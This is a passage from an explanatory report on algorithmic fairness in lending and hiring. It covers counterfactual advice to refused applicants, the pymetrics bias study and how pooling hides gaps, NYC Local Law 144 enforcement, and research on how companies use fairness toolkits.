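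The study asked companies to find changes that would get each of the 3,000 refused applicants approved within 12 months. It told them which inputs could change in that time and how much people's records usually did change. The researchers then ran the suggested changes through the models:

| Model | Average number of changes suggested | Applicants approved after the changes | Suggested changes outside the range seen in the data |
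|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost got 98 per cent of applicants approved, but it suggested an average of 235 changes each. One tool for the logistic regression got everyone approved with four changes, but 52 per cent of its changes were larger than any that real applicants had made in a year. Some of the 3,000 applicants were so far above the cut-off that no realistic advice would have helped them. The study did not separately analyse applicants who only just missed the cut-off, which would have been a fairer test of the tools.

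The reasons given for a refusal were also a poor guide to getting approved. With XGBoost, the four reasons and the suggested changes had no input in common for 37 per cent of applicants. This can happen because the biggest cause of a refusal may be an old default that nobody can undo, while the easiest improvement is to a different input. When two companies advised the same applicant about the XGBoost model, they had no suggestion in common 88 per cent of the time, although some suggestions may have been closely related.

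Good advice can go out of date before the applicant has followed it. If the applicant in the example pays off £4,000 from her wages, but the bank meanwhile lowers its cut-off from 10 to 8 per cent, it will refuse her again unless her older credit applications have dropped out of the count. Replacing the model can have the same effect. When the better SHAP tools explained XGBoost's and the larger neural network's decisions on the same applicants, the reasons overlapped by only 30 per cent, or about one reason in four. Switching between these two models would barely change the bank's accuracy, but it would leave most applicants working on the wrong things.

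A bank that wants its advice to be useful could promise to honour it for a fixed period, such as a year. Before sending the advice, the bank should run the changes it recommends through the model, along with likely side effects such as a new loan. It can later count how many people who followed the advice got a loan. Neither American nor European law clearly requires this much. US lenders only have to describe the reasons for a refusal, and the EU court said that it "could" be appropriate to tell people how different data would have changed the result.

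### When the lender chooses the explanation

The lender chooses the explanation and has an interest in the outcome if the applicant disputes the refusal. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations produced after the fact cannot settle such disputes, because several methods may give different but defensible answers, there is often no agreed truth to check them against, and the party with something to hide chooses which answer to present.

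American rules make this possible. They let a lender work out its reasons by comparing an applicant's scores with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. The average applicant gets 30 and 20, so she falls furthest short on income. People who only just pass average 22 and 24, so by that comparison she falls furthest short on credit history. If she has evidence that the lender recorded her income wrongly, it can avoid an argument by using the second comparison, which the rules also accept, and citing her credit history.

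The study by Blattner and colleagues supports part of this argument, since even its best tools often gave different reasons. But it also partly answers the argument, because an outsider who doesn't know the true reasons can still use the lookalike test to expose bad ones. If the bank tells an applicant that four inputs explain her refusal, and the model approves many people with nearly the same four values, the explanation has failed, whatever method produced it. The test makes it harder for a lender to give bad explanations undetected, although it can't show which of two good explanations to prefer.

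The test only helps if someone other than the lender can run it. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes the conflict of interest that arises when a developer produces the information about its own system, judges that information and decides what to do about it. An applicant who has only the lender's letter can't check its reasons on her own. The EU court's procedure for trade secrets would help her, because a regulator or judge could see what the company had withheld. Independent monitors can also examine a lender's model with inside access, as one did at the online lender Upstart in reports published from 2021.

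The bank can reduce the conflict without waiting for a regulator. It can choose its method and comparison group before it sees any disputed case, and use the same ones for every applicant. It can also let an outside auditor pick a random sample of refusals and run the lookalike test on them, separately for each group of applicants.

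## Reading a bias audit

The bank's hiring vendor may also supply a bias audit, a report comparing how its tool treats different groups. New York City requires one for many hiring tools. An audit can hide large gaps between groups even when every figure in it is correct, as records from the vendor pymetrics show.

### A vendor that tried to remove bias

pymetrics screened job applicants with online games instead of CVs. Its 16 games measured traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, the company trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics also set out to debias every model it built.

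Researchers at pymetrics compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under American employment law. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The study defined adverse impact as a statistically significant gap with an impact ratio below 0.8.

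For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) then obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

### One set of records, two results

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent from white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes comfortably. For Asian applicants it is 53.3 / 58.3, or 0.91.

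But US guidelines assess each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They tested whether each gap was larger than chance would explain:

z = (difference in selection rates) / √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. A gap is significant if z is at least 1.96, ignoring its sign. Suppose a model recommends 9 of 15 white applicants and 6 of 15 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.67, but z is only 1.1, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the model recommends 90 of 150 white applicants and 60 of 150 Black applicants, the ratio is the same but z is 3.5, so the gap is significant.

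| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People in the group who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |

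These counts include a correction for the number of tests, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 per cent. Without it, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 75 against Asian applicants. The higher figures may also matter to an employer, because a regulator could investigate a single position without applying the correction.

The gaps in the affected positions were large. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have received a recommendation, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives 29,320 missing recommendations and an average gap of about 25 points.

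A reporter should take these figures from the paper rather than from Stanford HAI's press summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. The summary reports that 26 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of Asian applicants applied to affected positions, but those are shares of applications. The shares of people are higher, at about 31 and 19 per cent, because someone who applies to several positions is counted if any one of them is affected.

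### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths test, the finance job against Black applicants and the other against white applicants, but the selection rates are equal when the two jobs are pooled. The pooled rates therefore hide the disadvantage Black applicants face in finance.

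Such neatly opposite gaps were probably not the main reason the pymetrics figures looked good, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling also dilutes a gap by mixing the affected positions with hundreds of others where the gap is small. Averaging the results by position does not solve this, because the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84, which still passes.

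Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in no single job. Suppose one job accepts 80 per cent of applicants from every group and another accepts 20 per cent. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 68 and 32 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.47. A bank that sees a bad pooled figure should check the results for each job before blaming the model.

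An audit's result depends on the choice of groups as well as the choice of jobs. Few positions showed adverse impact by sex alone (17 against women and one against men). But 43.84 per cent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That is higher than the figure for all Black applicants, though part of the difference may come from the method. Comparing more groups tends to raise the selection rate of the most selected group, and every other group is measured against that rate.

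### What the pymetrics study cannot show

About 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect it. As a result, fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data on Black applicants to test. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if employers that collected race data differed from those that didn't.

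The records also end in 2022, the year another company acquired pymetrics, and cover game-based tests, so they provide little evidence about a language model that reads CVs. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard. Even for American jobs, adverse impact alone does not make a test illegal. The researchers had no independent measure of whether the models picked good employees.

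The study did not compare the debiased models with the originals, which is the most important comparison for judging a bias-removal tool. Perhaps the originals had adverse impact in 30 per cent of positions and the company's work removed most of it, or perhaps it removed almost none. The study shows that gaps remained, but not how much debiasing reduced them, if at all. It also did not compare the models with human recruiters screening the same applicants, so it does not support the press summary's statement that "these tools increase racial bias".

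Checking a model during training is not enough. Even if the outside researchers were right that pymetrics had constrained the seven models they inspected, real applicants could still get unequal results. One possible reason, which nobody has tested here, is that the applicants differed from the people pymetrics used to balance its models. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model also looked balanced until the city tried it on new applicants.

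### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the law does not require the employer to offer one. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency responsible, began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

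The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but need not calculate them by age or disability. The auditor must also report how many people were of unknown sex or race, and may leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rules include a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although laws against discrimination would still apply. Ratios from small samples are also unstable. The example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If two more had done so, the ratio would have been 0.56. The rules do not require a test of whether each gap could be due to chance.

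For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. An employer may be far more selective. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00 between the women's rate and the men's. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of the interview rates is 0.33.

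The rules also allow pooling. In another of the city's examples, the auditor combines data that a vendor collected from several employers into one set of tables. An employer can rely on such an audit if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor its own data. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled figures and figures for each position. A vendor with results like those of pymetrics could therefore publish its ratio of 0.90 and comply.

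### Whether anyone checks

Many employers can decide for themselves that the law does not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A bank that gives equal weight to a score and an interview may not be covered. If a company's website has no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt, or uses no such tool.

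DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency had received few complaints. She also said it had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task, and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The lack of complaints turned out to be weak evidence of compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints by phone to the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of those calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,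 NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation. Because the sample included only companies that had published audits, it can't be used to estimate how many covered employers ignored the law altogether.

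DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office. But according to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process to find violations without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

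Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Law firms sell this kind of advice, so they have a reason to stress the risk. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, August 2026) still described enforcement as quiet but warned employers not to take that as a sign of safety. Buyers also can't infer from quiet enforcement that published audits are sound.

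Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. It does not require a published audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits. It also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so a bank may have to defend the quality of its audit in court.

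### Faults that group figures miss

In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, by applying for jobs it had invented. Its *Humanless Resources* describes how the group created ten identical listings for a technologist and ten candidates with the same CV, then sent one candidate to each listing. The group also sent all ten candidates to a single listing, and repeated the whole test for a legal officer.

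Both products gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both products also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written using the language of the job description than to human-written CVs, even though only the human-written ones named employers and universities.

Talenteria (2026) replied that its product supports recruiters and does not replace them. That matters less if recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications. The test covered only two products and two roles, and it did not examine race or sex. Still, two copies of the same CV should get the same result under any reasonable hiring standard.

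An impact ratio would not reveal this fault. A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would select about half of every group and get a ratio close to 1. Randomness can even help a biased tool pass. Suppose a tool selects 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.67. If it instead decided half the cases by coin toss, the rates would be 55 and 45 per cent, and the ratio would rise to 0.82 without any woman being assessed more fairly. The bank can check for randomness by submitting the same CVs several times and counting how many decisions change.

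The pymetrics models tended to reject the same people repeatedly. The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, which was the average, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues compared the results more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

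Some of these people may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose, and the records don't show whether they were. But when the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52. If a person is rejected everywhere she applies, neither a single employer's audit nor equal selection rates for her group would reveal it.

### Questions to ask about an audit

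A bank that receives an audit can put these questions to the vendor, and an official or a reporter can ask most of them about a published summary:

- Who paid the auditor, and who chose the data? The auditor should be able to publish an unwelcome result.
- Which jobs and employers do the figures cover? The bank needs them for each kind of job it will fill, from its own applicants if it already uses the tool.
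- What counts as being selected? If the bank will interview one applicant in ten, a ratio based on the median score is the wrong one.
- How many people are in each group, and how many have no recorded race or sex? An audit that covers 40 per cent of applicants needs an explanation of who is missing.
- Which gaps are larger than chance would explain, and how many jobs had too few applicants to tell? A job that nobody could test has not passed.
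- Which version of the model did the auditor test, and when do the data end? A vendor that has retrained the model since then needs new results.
- What were the same figures before debiasing, and for the recruiters the tool would replace? Without them, the audit can show how large the gaps are but not whether the tool reduced them.
- Does the same application get the same result twice?
- Do the people the tool recommends do the job better than those it rejects? The bank may need this evidence to defend a gap, and without it has little reason to buy the tool at all.
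- What did the vendor change after the last bad result? If it has never had one, the bank should ask how many jobs it tested separately.

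## Checking how organisations use the tools

When a product is biased, a fairness tool helps only if the vendor's staff run it, understand the result and persuade a manager to change or delay the product. If they run it but a later step fails, the vendor can still truthfully tell the bank that it uses the tool.

### Wider use, little support

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, dated from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, many participants had never heard of toolkits such as Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. Those who tested for fairness usually did so on their own initiative or after a public complaint, and some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. Since 2023, researchers have found more teams with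 a regular procedure for fairness testing. These teams use the free toolkits and adapt SHAP and LIME to their own needs. Some employers count good documentation towards performance targets.

Practitioners lack the training and support to use these tools well. More than 120 of the studies report that practitioners don't have the expertise for this work, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than building and releasing products. In more than 100, practitioners found the tools and guidelines too general for their specific tasks. For example, fairness toolkits mostly test a finished model's outputs and give little help with labelling data or deciding what to predict, which is often where bias enters. In finance, hiring and healthcare, some companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

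Most of the evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and ran controlled experiments in only two. Some of the apparent progress may come from who agreed to talk, since a company with a good procedure has more reason to let its staff describe it. One study partly avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but that doesn't show that their products changed.

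Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, where Fairlearn began, though they report many findings that are unflattering to companies. They left out studies that covered only public bodies, so the review says little about how a welfare office, for example, uses such tools. Most of the included studies concern conventional predictive models, and organisations may work differently with language models.

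Less encouragingly, *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found that software professionals still improvise their fairness tests and rarely use the published tools in everyday work. This and the earlier finding could both be true if the toolkits have spread among specialist teams but not among the people who test ordinary software.

### Running every measure and choosing afterwards

In a 2023 study led by Balayn, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. In the loan example with groups A and B, a team could report the two measures that were equal and leave out the gap in wrongful refusals, and every number in its report would be correct. A bank can guard against this by asking for a dated record, made before the tests, of which measures the team chose and why.

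Other errors are probably honest. Deng and colleagues describe toolkit users who tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which leaves proxies for sex in place. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which data scientists trusted charts from explainability tools without fully understanding them, and used the charts to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. A tool can therefore make a faulty model look better to the person responsible for finding the fault.

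A correct result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), practitioners thought aloud as they worked. They wanted help putting fairness problems in context and discussing them with non-technical colleagues, who often decide whether to release a product. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, testers also had to meet deadlines set by the product team and had time for only a superficial check.

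The company that wants to test a model may also lack the data it needs. For example, a vendor knows how its hiring model works, but the bank that buys it may hold the only records of applicants' race and sex. If the contract does not specify who supplies these records and who runs the test, each company can reasonably say that testing was the other's job.

### Tools that nobody maintains

Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, examined 62 free fairness tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 32 per cent, or about 20 tools, had any code changes in the past year. Even that figure may overstate how many are maintained, since a single small edit counted as activity. An unmaintained tool may stop working when the software it depends on changes, and its errors may go unfixed.

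Of the 62 tools, 30 only detect bias, while the other 32 offer ways to reduce it. A vendor that says it "uses a fairness toolkit" may therefore have measured bias without trying to reduce it. Fifty-two of the tools handle models that sort cases into categories, such as approve or refuse, but only 10 support language models. Mim and colleagues worked from the tools' documentation and related papers, so their counts show what the tools offer but not whether the tools work.

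Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, tried to run 41 fairness-testing tools, allowing two hours for each, and succeeded with five. Many of the others had poor instructions or needed extensive changes before they would run. Of the five that worked, only Scikit-fairness was regularly updated and usable on a wide range of data. The other four had received no updates since the research behind them ended, and mainly suited particular datasets, such as the Adult census records.

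Two hours is a short trial, and a bank that needs a tool can spend longer on it. AI Fairness 360 was among the 41 tools but not the five, although practitioners in other studies use it. The test is a better guide to what happens when a busy employee tries an unfamiliar tool than to what a committed team could achieve.

### Faulty measures in official guidance

Organisations that lack expertise often turn to governments and international bodies for advice. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, examined 18 "AI governance tools", a term that covers questionnaires and guidelines as well as software. Seven of the 18, or 39 per cent, mentioned, recommended or incorporated a measure that the researchers considered unsuitable:

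| Publisher | What Kaye and Dixon found |
|---|---|
| Chile's public procurement agency | Mentions LIME as a possible way to explain a model |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Teaches Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, in a workbook |
| NITI Aayog, an Indian government body | Briefly mentions SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Refers to the four-fifths rule and to toolkits that draw on it; an earlier document suggests SHAP or LIME |
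| Singapore's media and technology regulator | Offers software, AI Verify, that runs SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office | Mentions AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |
| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Lists 15 unsuitable items in a catalogue of tools |

The four-fifths rule comes from American employment guidelines of 1978. Under those guidelines, a gap too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one sometimes does not. In June 2023 the head of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law called the rule "a check", one standard that investigators use at the start. The rule's 0.8 threshold has no such legal background in a Singaporean bank or a European welfare office.

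The impact ratio can also give absurd results outside hiring. Suppose a welfare office investigates 1 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another. The favourable outcome is not being investigated, which applies to 99 per cent of the first group and 96 per cent of the second, so the impact ratio is 0.97. The system passes easily, although people in the second group are four times as likely to be investigated.

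The 80 per cent rule is often built into software, where a user may not notice it. AI Fairness 360, for example, includes the Disparate Impact Remover. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) describes this method as changing how the data are distributed while keeping people's ranking within their own group. The method's documentation cites a 2015 paper that measures disparate impact against the 80 per cent threshold. A developer outside the United States could apply the method without learning that the threshold began as a rough screen for American employers.

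The second fault concerns SHAP and LIME. Kaye and Dixon object that these methods usually explain one decision at a time and rely on simple approximations, which can mislead when the model is complex. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists could not accurately describe what SHAP scores meant, and some trusted the tool because it was popular. AI Verify uses SHAP to show how inputs affect a model's predictions overall. That can help a developer, but an official should not take a low score for race as proof of fairness, because the model may be relying on other inputs that correlate with race.

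The problem looks less serious in the table than "over a third" suggests. Mentioning AI Fairness 360, which has dozens of measures, is very different from applying the four-fifths rule, and the lending study found that SHAP can identify useful reasons for a refusal when the software ranks inputs properly. The criticism is stronger for the Monetary Authority of Singapore, AI Verify and the development bank's workbook, because they go beyond a passing mention of a method or toolkit. However, the Monetary Authority also warned that explanation methods might introduce bias, and AI Verify's documentation states that passing its tests does not guarantee a system is free of bias.

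In *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the criticism but could not vet every item in its catalogue and did not endorse the items listed. It was working on a way for people to report problems. A listing in such a catalogue is therefore not evidence of quality. Kaye and Dixon finished their research on October 31, 2023, and the recommendations in these seven tools may have changed since then, so it is worth checking the current edition before using one.

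### Whether anyone tests the effect

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, reviewed 37 publications to see how toolmakers and other researchers test such tools. The publications covered 27 tools, including software, documentation templates and workshop guides. Most tested usability, meaning how easily people can use a tool. Only four directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool causes the intended change.

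In a typical test, one person works at a computer with a public dataset, such as Adult or the COMPAS re-arrest records. One test asked participants to imagine that they made their team's decisions and then review a colleague's analysis. Such tests leave out managers who won't pay for the extra work and launch dates that nobody will move. Someone who can find a gap between groups in half an hour in the laboratory can spend months at work failing to get anyone to fix it.

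Making a tool easier to use can make it less effective. Berman and colleagues point to a study in which an automated tool saved time but risked leaving people with a poorer understanding because they explored the data less. Many of these tools are meant to make developers stop and reconsider how they work, but their makers often judge them by how little they disrupt existing routines.

Berman and colleagues chose their small sample for variety, so the proportions may not hold for all such tools. Companies may also run tests they never publish. But the finding agrees with the larger review by Kuehnert and colleagues, in which most tools came with no evidence of such checks.

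Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) built Bita, a chatbot for software testers, because existing fairness tools are hard to use. They tried it on scenarios based on two real systems, a sign language translator and a lipstick application. The chatbot flagged that the translator's test plan left out older signers, and it suggested testing the lipstick application on a range of skin tones. Both points are sensible, but they do not show that testers who use the chatbot find more bias, or that anyone fixes what they find.

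Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where researchers compare pupils who receive a new curriculum with similar pupils who do not. A large company could likewise give a fairness tool to a random half of its product teams and count how many teams in each half change a model before release. Few companies have enough teams for such a trial. If 40 per cent of teams would change a model without the tool and 60 per cent with it, the company would need about 95 teams in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The software may also change during the trial.

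### A show of responsibility or a help to advocates

Critics say companies adopt these tools mainly to look responsible. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2024 that describe organisations using fairness or transparency tools for public relations without addressing the underlying harm. In other studies, practitioners feared their own reviews were turning into box-ticking, and some used the term "ethics washing".

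Employment law offers a precedent. Edelman, whose research Deng and colleagues discuss, found that American companies responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of proper care, even where the treatment of workers had not changed. Connecticut's new law, which lets courts consider anti-bias testing, could create a similar incentive if judges look only at whether a company ran a test.

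Defenders reply that a tool gives a worried employee evidence and a procedure. Practitioners who previously had to build everything themselves have praised the toolkits. One study found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their employer helped them learn the toolkits. Product teams also said that a Google guidebook showed them risks to customers they had overlooked. Employees who want more time or money for this work often point to regulation or customers' demands, so a bank that asks a vendor for test results may help the vendor's employees argue for tests they already want to run.

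Critics and defenders of the tools both rely mostly on interviews. Employees who accuse their own company of using the tools for show have little to gain by it, so their accounts are good evidence that this happens, though not of how often. The defenders have reasonable evidence that the tools help people start testing and keep doing it. But these studies examine work inside companies and do not measure whether applicants or customers end up better off.

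An analyst can use a report from AI Fairness 360 to delay a launch, and her employer can use the same report to defend it. The outcome depends largely on who has the authority to stop the launch. Some researchers have proposed review boards for algorithms, modelled on those that approve medical research, but such boards remain rare and often lack clear authority.

The bank can ask its vendor for a list of the last 20 models that went through fairness testing, with the gap the tool found in each, who decided what to do about it and what changed. If nothing changed, the models may all have been good, or the test results may not affect decisions. To find out which, the vendor can put a model with a known gap through its normal review, without warning the reviewers, and see whether anyone stops it before release.
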